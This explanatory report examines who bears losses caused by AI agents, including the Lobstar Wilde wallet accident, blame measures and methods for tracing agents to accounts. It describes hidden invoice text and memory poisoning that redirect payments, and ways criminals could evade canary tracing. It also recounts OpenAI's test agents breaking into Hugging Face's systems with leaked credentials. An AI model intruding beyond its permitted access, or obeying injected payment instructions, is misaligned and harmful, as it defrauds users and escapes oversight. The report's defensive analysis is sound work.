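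Now suppose the user adds a list of approved payees that the agent can't edit. A thief whose account is not on the list gets nothing, even if the agent follows the thief's instructions perfectly. Some attacks may come from sellers who are already on the list, such as a dishonest merchant the user has bought from before. If these account for one exposure in ten, the calculation becomes:

100 × 0.01 × £50 = £50

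The list therefore prevents £450 of expected loss a month, but it also blocks legitimate purchases. If the agent makes 200 of these a month and 30 involve new sellers or new bank accounts, the list blocks all 30. They might include a first order from a cheaper supplier, an emergency call-out by a plumber, or a payment to an existing supplier that really has changed banks. Reviewing each one for three minutes instead would take the user an hour and a half a month.

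That trade-off may suit a firm that pays the same dozen suppliers every month, but it suits a shopping agent much less well, because a large part of the agent's purpose is to find better prices from unfamiliar sellers. The cap also stops every legitimate purchase above £50 unless a person approves it.

The loss in a single month could also be much higher than the expected loss, which assumes that ten of the 1,000 exposures succeed on average. An attack that works once on an agent will often work again, as it did in the contest session that produced 67 of APort Vault's 140 failures. If every exposure in a month succeeded, the £50 cap would still allow a loss of £50,000.

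A monthly budget limits that total. With a budget of £2,000, the user could lose at most £2,000 a month, however many attacks succeeded. The budget would also stop legitimate purchases once it ran out, so the user has to set it high enough to cover an ordinary month's spending. When Ghosh ran 200 random harmless transactions in sessions of 40, the session budget stopped nine of them because ordinary trading costs had used it up.

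## Why is it hard to say who caused a loss that nobody intended?

If the firm that paid the £840 invoice never finds the thief, it will want to know whether anyone else should bear the loss. People often call this a problem of attribution, but that word covers four separate questions:

- **Whose agent was it?** Tracing answers this by finding the account or operator behind the agent.
- **What caused the payment?** Causal attribution looks for the input, component or step that brought it about.
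- **What had the user authorised?** The evidence might be a mandate, an approval screen or the limits in the agent's settings.
- **Who should answer for the loss?** This is the question of responsibility, and it depends on how people ought to have behaved as well as on what happened.

The firm's agent paid the invoice, but the hidden sentence made it send the money to the wrong account. The firm had authorised routine payments below £1,000, but presumably not payments to fraudsters. The firm, its bank and the model developer could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about who should bear the loss.

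*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people around an agent often hold its owner responsible by default, although the agents it studied did not reliably act as if they answered to their owners. It leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the person whose message triggered the behaviour, or the organisation that deployed the agent.

### Cases with and without an attacker

People rarely seriously dispute who caused a loss when the victim can find the attacker. In the Grok and Bankr theft, community members reportedly obtained the attacker's personal details, and most of the money was returned. Nobody needed to divide the blame for the loss between Grok's translation and Bankr's missing block.

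When the attacker has disappeared, the victim can recover money only from people who meant no harm, even though the attacker is the most to blame. Attackers can exploit this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that they can design an attack to spread accountability across the developer, the operator, the user and the makers of the agent's tools.

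Some losses involve no attacker. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) divides these accidents into failures of the agent, such as misreading a goal, and failures of a well-meaning operator, such as giving the agent too much authority. The best-documented accident with an agent's wallet involved both kinds of failure.

### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger cryptocurrency with a market value of about $441,000. Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built and ran the agent, wrote as pashpashpash to explain the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

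Pash built the agent with OpenClaw, a framework for running personal agents. He gave it an X account, access to trading services and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he told it to make no mistakes and wanted it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet, and gave the wallet 5% of the supply, or about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

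The loss then happened in five steps:

1. A tool call appeared in the agent's conversation with a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider rejected every later request, because each one included the faulty name as part of the conversation.
2. OpenClaw could not save what the agent knew. It normally summarises a long conversation and first prompts the agent to write important facts to disk. But the summary needed a working call to the model, and the prompt to save came only when a conversation approached its maximum length.
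3. Pash started a new session. The agent's files survived, but it had never written its token holding to a file.
4. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It resumed its habit of giving tokens away but did not recover the fact that it already held 52 million of them.
5. An X user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterwards, took the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

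At that day's price, $300 would have bought roughly 35,000 tokens. The agent sent nearly 1,500 times as many.

Pash first suspected a prompt injection but concluded that there had been none. The story about the uncle may have been false, but it came with a request for $320, so it could explain only a small gift. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes the transfer to the agent misunderstanding the request. An AI system wrote that summary, and Pash's explanation is more convincing because it shows where the wrong number came from. Some traders wondered whether the episode was a publicity stunt.

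#### How much did anyone lose?

The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, or 9% of their market value. There were probably too few buyers for so many tokens at once. Pash would have had the same difficulty selling them, so $441,000 overstates the cash he lost.

The publicity then pushed up the price of the tokens, which were soon worth almost $550,000 on paper. It also brought in trading fees, which helped to raise the value of the agent's wallet above $300,000. Pash had paid nothing for the tokens. Anyone assessing his loss could therefore defend a figure of $40,000, $441,000 or $550,000, or argue that he came out ahead.

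#### Who contributed what

Pash's own decisions contributed most. He gave the agent control of the wallet with no effective limit on transfer size, and he encouraged it to keep going after the reset without checking whether it had an accurate record of the wallet's contents. He was also running an old version of OpenClaw and understood that a newer one had fixed the fault that caused the crash. He wrote that he had known about all these risks and "still had an oversight that cost real money". A deterministic check that capped each gift at $500 would have prevented the loss.

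OpenClaw's developers provided no way to save the agent's knowledge before a crash, and their software let one overlong name make a whole conversation unusable. The model developer's product misread the balance and may also have produced the faulty name, though Pash was not sure how the name arose. The recipient did not cause the mistake. They must have noticed receiving far more than $320, but that matters more to whether they should have kept the money than to why the agent sent it.

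The strangers who gave the wallet its 52 million tokens also contributed to the loss. Without their gift, the agent would have had only about $300 worth to send. Yet hardly anyone would blame them, so a person can be a necessary cause of a loss without being at fault.

### Four necessary causes of one payment

The £840 payment also had several necessary causes. Suppose that it required hidden text in the invoice, a model susceptible to that text, the absence of a payee check at the firm, and the absence of a check at the bank that would have stopped the transfer. If each factor is 1 when present and 0 when absent, then:

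payment = text × model × firm × bank

Changing any factor to 0 prevents the payment, so each is a but-for cause, meaning the loss would not have happened without it. Courts commonly require a but-for cause before they hold someone liable, but here the test does not distinguish between the thief, the developer, the firm and the bank.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that allows for degrees. A factor's degree of responsibility is:

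1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is decisive and has a degree of 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

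The invoice case resembles the 6–5 election. The payment already depends on each of the four factors, so k is 0 and each factor has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 4, so they are not shares of the loss.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, does produce shares. Imagine adding the four factors one at a time in a random order and assigning the payment to whichever factor completes the set. There are 24 possible orders, and each factor comes last in six of them:

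6 / 24 = 1/4

Each party's share of the loss would be £210. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, based on what each group could have prevented. Any one of these four parties could have prevented the payment alone, so the shares are again equal. They also point out that the Shapley value is the only method that meets three reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the total, renaming the parties changes nothing, and a party that contributes at least as much as another to every group never gets a smaller share.

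*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that a degree of responsibility can be compared across cases, while a Shapley share only ranks the parties within one case.

An investigator can also change the shares by describing the same facts differently. Suppose the bank lacked two checks, either of which would have stopped the transfer, and the investigator counts them as two factors instead of one. Each of the five factors then gets 20%, and the bank's total rises from 25% to 40%.

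### Can costs and knowledge separate the thief from the firm?

Friedenberg and Halpern's full measure takes account of how costly it would have been to prevent the harm. If a party could certainly have prevented the loss at an extra cost c, its weight is:

(N − c) / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how much they affect the weights. Suppose N is 1,000 and preventing the loss would have cost the thief nothing, the firm 100, the bank 400 and the developer 800. These numbers are invented, but they reflect that setting up a list of approved payees is much easier than building a model that nobody can fool. The weights are then 1.0 for the thief, 0.9 for the firm, 0.6 for the bank and 0.2 for the developer.

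A group's blame equals the highest weight among its members, because the group could have chosen the cheapest way to prevent the loss. The Shapley value then divides the total blame of 1.0 in layers. All four parties share the first 0.2. The thief, the firm and the bank share the next 0.4, the thief and the firm share the next 0.3, and the thief alone takes the last 0.1.

| Party | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share, ignoring costs | Shapley share, with costs |
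|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Firm | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Bank | 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Model developer | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The thief comes first in this ranking only because not stealing is counted as costing nothing. If the firm could have added its check for free, the firm and the thief would each have a share of 0.38. If giving up the £840 counted as a cost to the thief, the thief's share would drop to 0.04, the lowest of the four. Friedenberg and Halpern let whoever applies the measure choose the costs, and they accept that society's view of those costs may be more appropriate than the party's own. But using society's view to exclude the thief's lost profit already assumes that stealing is wrong.

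Considering what each party knew does not solve the problem either. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. Only the marksman with that rifle is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

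A business owner who had never heard of prompt injection would have no blame by this measure. A lawyer could reply that the relevant beliefs are the ones the owner should have had, which Chockler and Halpern allow. The measure is less helpful with the thief. If hidden text succeeds about once in 35 attempts, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Sol, a thief who knows this has a degree of blame of only about 0.03 for a payment that results. The thief's intent to steal the money doesn't raise that figure, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definition.

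### A standard of expected conduct

To separate the thief from a careless firm, someone has to decide how each should have behaved. The thief deliberately broke a rule that everyone knows. The firm's blame depends on whether a sensible business would let an agent pay unfamiliar accounts without a check. The bank's depends on whether its checks were as good as other banks', and the developer's on whether it tested its model against known attacks and warned its customers about the remaining risk.

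Researchers have begun to add such standards to their formal work. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a definition of causation that accounts for what is normal, since people more readily call something a cause if it is unusual. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a framework with nine factors, including causation, a person's role, knowledge and intent, and whether the harm was foreseeable. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that blame could shift towards a party that ran its agent under negligent policies.

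A standard of conduct makes the causal analysis more useful. The firm's missing check was a necessary cause and perhaps also a failure to take reasonable care. The strangers' gift to Lobstar Wilde was also a necessary cause, but giving away tokens breaks no obvious duty to the recipient.

### When two poisoned sources would each have been enough

Suppose two accomplices had each planted the thief's bank details, one in the invoice and the other in the agent's memory, and either entry alone would have been enough to redirect the payment. Neither accomplice's act passes the but-for test, because the agent would still have paid the thief without it.

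Both texts do count as causes under Chockler and Halpern's measure. The payment would depend on the first text only if the second were absent. That is one change, so k is 1 and each text has a degree of 1/2. The model, the firm and the bank still have a degree of 1, twice that of either accomplice's text.

The Shapley value gives an even odder result. Five factors can be ordered in 120 ways, and an accomplice's text completes the set only when it comes fourth and the other text comes last. That happens in six orders, so each text gets 6/120, or 5%. The model, the firm and the bank get 30% each. Working together cuts the thieves' combined share from 25% to 10%, so the Shapley value would be an absurd rule for dividing the loss.

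The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test for cases like this one, and Halpern compares it with the formal definition of causation. Under the test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The invoice text counts as a cause because it is a necessary part of a sufficient set that also includes the susceptible model and the two missing checks. The planted memory counts as a cause in the same way.

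The answer changes if the agent paid before it retrieved the false memory, because the invoice text would then be the only poisoned source that caused the payment. Chockler and Halpern describe two people throwing rocks at a bottle. The rock that arrives second did not break the bottle, even though it would have if the first had missed. An investigator therefore needs to know what was in the agent's context when it paid, as well as what the thieves had planted.

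### Is there a responsibility gap?

A standard of conduct can show who fell short, but everyone may have taken reasonable care. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because that party can predict and control what the machine does. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither could have foreseen. Matthias argued that blaming them would then be unfair, since nobody had enough control. In his view, society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes no one is responsible.

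AI agents fit parts of this description. No programmer wrote a rule telling Lobstar Wilde to treat its whole balance as its latest purchase. The problem may grow with several agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* argues that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no single endpoint. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes a way to measure how far an automated system acted intentionally, for use after an unintended harm. Even a reliable measure would not enable the agent to repay the money.

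Madeleine Clare Elish warned of a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator with little control can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. An employee who must approve dozens of payments a day based on an agent's descriptions could end up in this position. Pash was not in this position because he had set up the system himself and understood how it worked.

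Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a military commander who deploys an autonomous weapon has control over whether it causes harm, and that similar reasoning applies to many other kinds of delegation. By this argument, Pash was responsible because he chose to give the agent a wallet, even though he could not predict how the agent would misuse it. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

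Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci took a middle position in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They separated the difficulty of finding someone to blame from other gaps, such as having nobody who can explain a system's behaviour or who feels a duty to prevent harm. A full execution trace might help explain the behaviour without showing that anybody deserves blame.

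The critics are most persuasive when the general kind of failure is well known. Pash could not have predicted the exact sequence that began with an overlong name, but anyone could have predicted that an agent with an uncapped wallet might send too much. A firm that lets its agent pay new accounts unchecked can likewise predict the general kind of loss. Matthias's argument is stronger for a user who chose a well-tested agent, set sensible limits and lost money anyway. That user might still get compensation from an insurer, which can pay without blaming anybody.

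### Whom do people blame?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five experiments on how people judge such cases. Participants from the UK and the US read stories in which an AI system caused losses by hacking bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved. No outsider deceived the AI in these stories, so the results apply more to accidents and misuse than to the £840 invoice.

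In the first experiment, a user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to do so by hacking. On average, the 50 participants rated the AI 80 for causality and the user 42. The ratings for blame were similar, at 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as a greater cause than the AI (82 against 62), with a wider gap in blame (87 against 47). When the AI chose the method, the causality ratings reversed, to 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. Participants saw whoever decided to do something illegal as the greater cause, even when the other party carried it out.

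Participants also judged humans more severely than AI systems for the same conduct. In the third experiment, an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the banks. Participants rated the person about 93 for causality, compared with 80 for an AI that had made the same choice. They rated the party that had asked only for money 51 if it was human and 27 if it was an AI.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer discovered before release that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer skipped the safety tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions, with no significant difference in ratings. Mentioning the developer hardly changed the ratings for the AI but lowered those for the user. The drop was significant when the user had asked only for money, even though that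 user had left the AI unsupervised.

Carro and Lagnado find it notable, given the responsibility gap, that people still held a human developer responsible for a highly autonomous system. But Matthias claimed that such blame could be unfair, not that people would refuse to assign it. The developer in these stories had also behaved badly, so the experiment did not test a case in which everyone had been careful. The results give little support to Elish's worry, since participants did not put the blame on the user, who was the human closest to the AI.

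In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, participants rated the tool 78 for causality and the model 69. The user's causality rating fell to 25, about half its level when the story described a single AI system, and the user's blame rating fell from 50 to 28. The user had done the same thing in both stories, and participants did not have to divide a fixed total among the parties. A company could therefore make an agent's user look less responsible by describing the agent's components in more detail, or more responsible by calling the whole system "the AI".

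## How can an agent be traced to the account that runs it?

The firm that paid the £840 invoice knows that its own agent sent the money. But the fraudster may also have used an agent, perhaps to email invoices to thousands of firms and answer their questions. The firm would see only an email address and some plausible replies.

The evidence that could link such an agent to its operator is split between the victim and the vendor, the company that runs the model on its servers. The victim sees what the agent does, such as the emails it sends. The vendor sees the text going into and out of the model and knows which account each call belongs to. But the vendor does not see the emails going out, and it cannot tell from the victim's complaint which of its many sessions to examine. The victim may not know which vendor to ask.

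*Who Owns This Agent?* acknowledges that human attackers create the same difficulty and that investigators can solve individual cases with platform records, financial trails and legal process. The researchers worry that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case shows how two companies can investigate the same events without knowing it, although it was not a payment fraud.

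Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributed an intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company could study what the agents had done but could not tell who ran them. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* quotes the company as saying it did not know which model the agents used, or whether that model was a vendor's or one anybody could download.

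The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own research systems, and at first it found nothing linking this to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes how the connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and they and OpenAI had both found the same account on a third company's storage service.

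OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack while trying to report leaked credentials, as Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The credentials were useful as evidence because they were distinctive strings that both companies held. Investigators can also plant such a string.

### The canary protocol

*Who Owns This Agent?* calls a planted signal of this kind a canary. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants it on the victim's behalf. For the fraudster's invoice agent, the protocol would work like this:

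1. The authority puts a canary into something the agent will read. It might answer the invoice email with a question that includes a made-up case number.
2. It notes when the agent read the message and sends the canary to each participating vendor, with a narrow time window that allows for delays and differences between clocks.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. The search runs inside the vendor, so the authority does not see other customers' text.
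4. A vendor that finds matches ranks them. It can then warn or suspend an account, or pass the candidates to the authority for investigation.

The canary reaches the model by the same route as an indirect prompt injection, but it contains no instruction, so the agent only has to read it.

When an agent does not accept messages, the authority must guess where it will go next and plant the canary there, for instance in the files of the next company on a list the agent seems to be working through. A monitored file can record when the agent opens it. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but nobody is falsely accused.

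### Exact codes

The simplest canary is a random code. Eight characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits give 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possibilities. If a vendor has logged a billion calls and each has one chance of containing the same code by accident, the expected number of accidental matches is:

1,000,000,000 / 2,821,109,907,456 ≈ 0.0004

A call may contain many strings that look like codes, and with 100 in every call, the figure would rise to about 0.04. The time window lowers it again, because the vendor might need to search only a million calls instead of a billion. A more likely mistake is to find the real code but trace it to the wrong agent. If the firm's own email assistant also reads the message with the case number, the code will appear in the firm's session too.

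The researchers tested the protocol on agents that hold conversations, collect web pages, or attempt hacking challenges. With no filter, the search found every code planted in a conversation or in a server's response to a hacking agent. Codes in web pages were harder to find because software often strips or condenses a page before the model receives it. When another language model condensed the page, the eight most durable types of visible code each survived more than 60% of the time.

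A criminal who expects a canary can use software to rewrite every message before it reaches the model, which may remove the code. However, a crude filter that searched for canaries cut the hacking agent's success rate from 46% to 9%.

### Signals carried by meaning

A canary can survive rewriting if it consists of meaning or style instead of exact characters. In a conversation it might be the customer's mood or a habit of speech, and on a web page, the layout or purpose. None of these is distinctive alone, since many customers are angry, for example. The authority therefore picks a secret combination of properties. If it picks five from a list of 30, there are 142,506 possible combinations. The vendor uses a trained classifier to find sessions that contain most of the five.

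| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The fraudster's invoice agent most resembles the agents in the conversation tests, where a criminal who knew the list of properties could escape most matches. Planting nine properties helped, and in a separate test the vendor still found 84.7% of marked conversations after the same kind of rewriting. The rewriting also removed 27% of the numbers and 28% of the names in the messages, and an agent that discusses invoices would struggle without them.

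The criminal could instead drop any conversation that contained too many properties from the list. If a match requires six of the nine properties, this would avoid every match, but it would also drop 84.0% of ordinary conversations with potential victims, and the scammer would lose most of the business.

False matches limit what the vendor can conclude. Suppose 10,000 conversations are active in the time window and one of them is the fraudster's. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, about 150 innocent sessions would match too. The six-of-nine rule lowers the rate to 0.20%, or about 20 innocent sessions, but finds only 79.0% of marked conversations. Either way, investigators would get a shortlist made up mostly of innocent people's accounts.

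These rates may also overstate how well the method works. The conversations were synthetic, and no vendor searched its live logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which could have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions.

### Identifying agents in advance

Agents could instead identify themselves before they act. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about it, partly because investigators may not know whom to look into after an incident.

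An identifier needs a registry that records who is responsible for the agent, and the registry's reliability depends on how well it checks that information. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anybody register an agent. The entry shows which key controls the agent but not which person holds the key.

Anyone can copy a plain identifier, so a website also needs proof that the visitor is entitled to use it. Signed web requests, such as those in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, provide this proof. A shop that checks the signature learns which registered agent placed the order and whom to contact about it. If that agent serves millions of shoppers, its provider must still search its own records for the shopper behind the order.

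In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents. NIST asked which existing standards for logins and access could work for agents, and concentrated on agents inside organisations. An employer can refuse to let an unidentified agent into its systems, but a shop open to the public has less control because an agent using its ordinary pages can pass for a person.

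With advance identification, a merchant can learn which account runs an agent before accepting its order, whereas a canary helps only after an investigation has started. But a fraudster has little reason to register honestly. A compulsory identifier could also let websites track a law-abiding user's agent from shop to shop, which the canary protocol avoids.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to make shopping agents identify themselves. It first sent the AI company Perplexity a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), telling it to stop disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome and to identify Comet's agents openly. In its complaint, which the blog Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon argues that agents can act inside customers' password-protected accounts and that it needs to know about them to keep customers safe. Perplexity called the move a "threat to user choice" and compared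 its agent to an assistant or employee, according to Customer Experience Dive. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's letter left Comet free to keep shopping if it identified itself and followed Amazon's conditions.

Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in a district court, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the outcome depended on how Perplexity's Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian computer-hacking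 laws. The result might be different for an agent that contacted shops from its provider's own servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September.

The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in those laws, so it did not decide whether an agent must identify itself, and it left other kinds of claim open. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, just after blocking Meta's Muse, which it says does not identify itself while browsing. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The notice that Muse's users see cites conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The courts have yet to decide whether Amazon can enforce such conditions against the company that supplies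 the agent.

Even if Amazon won completely, the ruling would do little to help trace agents to accounts, because Amazon already knows which customer account is logged in. If agents identified themselves, Amazon would also learn that an agent is using the account and which company supplies it.

### Recognising an agent from its conversation

An investigator who has only the fraudster's messages may still be able to identify the model that wrote them. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had a language model hold ordinary conversations with agents built on six models, including that same model. A classifier using style and short sequences of text identified the right model 98% of the time from a few turns of conversation.

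The authority could use this to decide which vendor to ask first, but only if the model is one the classifier can identify. The six models were small or fairly old, and anyone can download four of them, so the names of those four would not point to a particular vendor.

The team also trained a program to predict whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same standing instructions. It scored 0.77 on agents whose instructions were not in its training data. The score is the chance that the program rates a random pair of conversations from the same agent as more alike than a random pair from different agents, so guessing would score 0.5. With 50 conversations per agent, the score rose to 0.94. The program scored 0.87 on real conversations with suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, some of whom may have been people.

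The police could use such a program to group complaints from different firms and then plant one canary per group. The program could not identify the account, and a score of 0.77 is too low to justify accusing anyone based on two conversations.

### Following money on a public blockchain

Investigators can trace a payment to its recipient even when they can't trace the agent's messages. Public blockchains such as Ethereum record every transfer, so anyone can follow stolen tokens from one address to the next. Addresses have no names attached, so investigators look for the point at which the tokens reach an exchange that checks its customers' identities, then ask the exchange or a court for the customer's name. A name can help recover the money, as it reportedly did in the Grok and Bankr theft.

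The trail becomes ambiguous when stolen money mixes with other money. Suppose a thief moves 3 stolen ether into a wallet that already holds 7 legitimate ether, then sends 5 to an exchange. If investigators divide the stolen money proportionally, 1.5 of the 5 count as stolen. If they assume that the first coins in are the first out, none do. If they treat everything from the wallet as tainted, all 5 do. The blockchain data don't determine which rule to use. Thieves can also obscure the trail by using a mixer, which pools many people's coins and pays them out to new addresses, or by moving the money to another blockchain.

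The same records can sometimes reveal who runs an agent. If an agent pays from its own wallet and the wallet's first funds came from an exchange, the exchange may know the operator.

The £840 went by bank transfer, which left no public trail, so only the banks can trace it. The receiving account may belong to a money mule, someone who lets thieves use their account.

### Agents that tracing cannot reach

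The canary protocol does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. *Who Owns This Agent?* argues that even sophisticated criminals tend to rent hosted models because these are more capable. This argument is more convincing for hacking than for invoice fraud, since a less capable downloaded model can write an email about an overdue bill.

A hosted model makes an agent easier to trace only if the vendor cooperates and still has the logs. The researchers assume an honest vendor that keeps them, but a vendor in another country might ignore a request for the logs, and some vendors agree not to store certain business customers' text. The account may also belong to an intermediary. If a company builds a shopping service on a hosted model, the vendor's records identify that company, which must then search its own records for the user.

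Authorities could also misuse the protocol. A government could plant a code in a banned newspaper's website and ask vendors which users' agents had read it, and the request would look much like one in a fraud case. The researchers want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate basis, to limit and record them, and to review each match before acting on it. These safeguards protect users only if someone independent can check the requests. Searching for meaning is also more intrusive than searching for a code, because the vendor has to run a classifier over every session in the window.

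### An account is not yet a culprit

Accounts can be stolen, so an investigator who relies on the name on an account may blame a bystander. In the Hugging Face case, the storage account that helped connect the two investigations belonged to an uninvolved user of that service. OpenAI's agents had accessed it with a credential that somebody had exposed online.

Tracing an agent to its operator's account may still not identify the fraudster. If a fraudster hijacked a firm's agent and made it send fake invoices to the firm's customers, a canary would correctly lead to the firm, but the firm would be another victim. The vendor's log of the session could help show this, because it records what the agent read before it sent the invoices.

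## How can an investigator find the step that caused the payment?

An investigator can trace an agent to its account and still not know why the agent paid. Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the user's task.

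The user may have given the agent access to the shop account weeks earlier, and the retailer's software checks only that this access is still valid. The order can therefore go through despite an instruction not to buy, because that instruction never leaves the agent provider's system.

### Connecting the records

Luitel lists five conditions for a usable chain of evidence:

1. A verifiable record ties the user's account to the task and to the agent that acted at that time.
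2. The agent has limits specific to the task, such as "no purchase".
3. A verifiable link connects the records of every company involved.
4. Software checks each action against the limits before it happens.
5. Nobody can alter a record later without leaving a detectable trace.

Luitel suggests linking the records with a task reference, a random identifier for one job that every company stores with its own record. Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026), which carries the same article, explains that the reference gives the agent no authority by itself. The reference should be short-lived, because even a random identifier could help companies follow a person from one service to another.

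AP2's mandates meet some of these conditions, but the protocol does not specify how long companies must keep the evidence. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents to keep real-time records but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

Connected records would probably settle the dispute over the shirt, since the purchase broke an explicit limit. They would help less with the £840 invoice, because that payment was within the agent's limit. An investigator needs the agent's execution trace to learn why the money went to a new account.

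### Logs that reveal tampering

The company that holds the trace may be tempted to change it, especially if the trace shows the company's own mistake. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The software computes each log entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

A simplified hash chain shows the effect. Each new hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the last three digits of the account number in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits of the result. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero. Suppose someone later edits the first entry from 678 to 412, so that the invoice seems to have contained the supplier's usual account.

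| Log entry | Account ends in | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the invoice | 678 | 678 | 412 |
| Agent looks up the supplier's usual account | 412 | 158 | 296 |
| Agent sends £840 | 678 | 784 | 750 |

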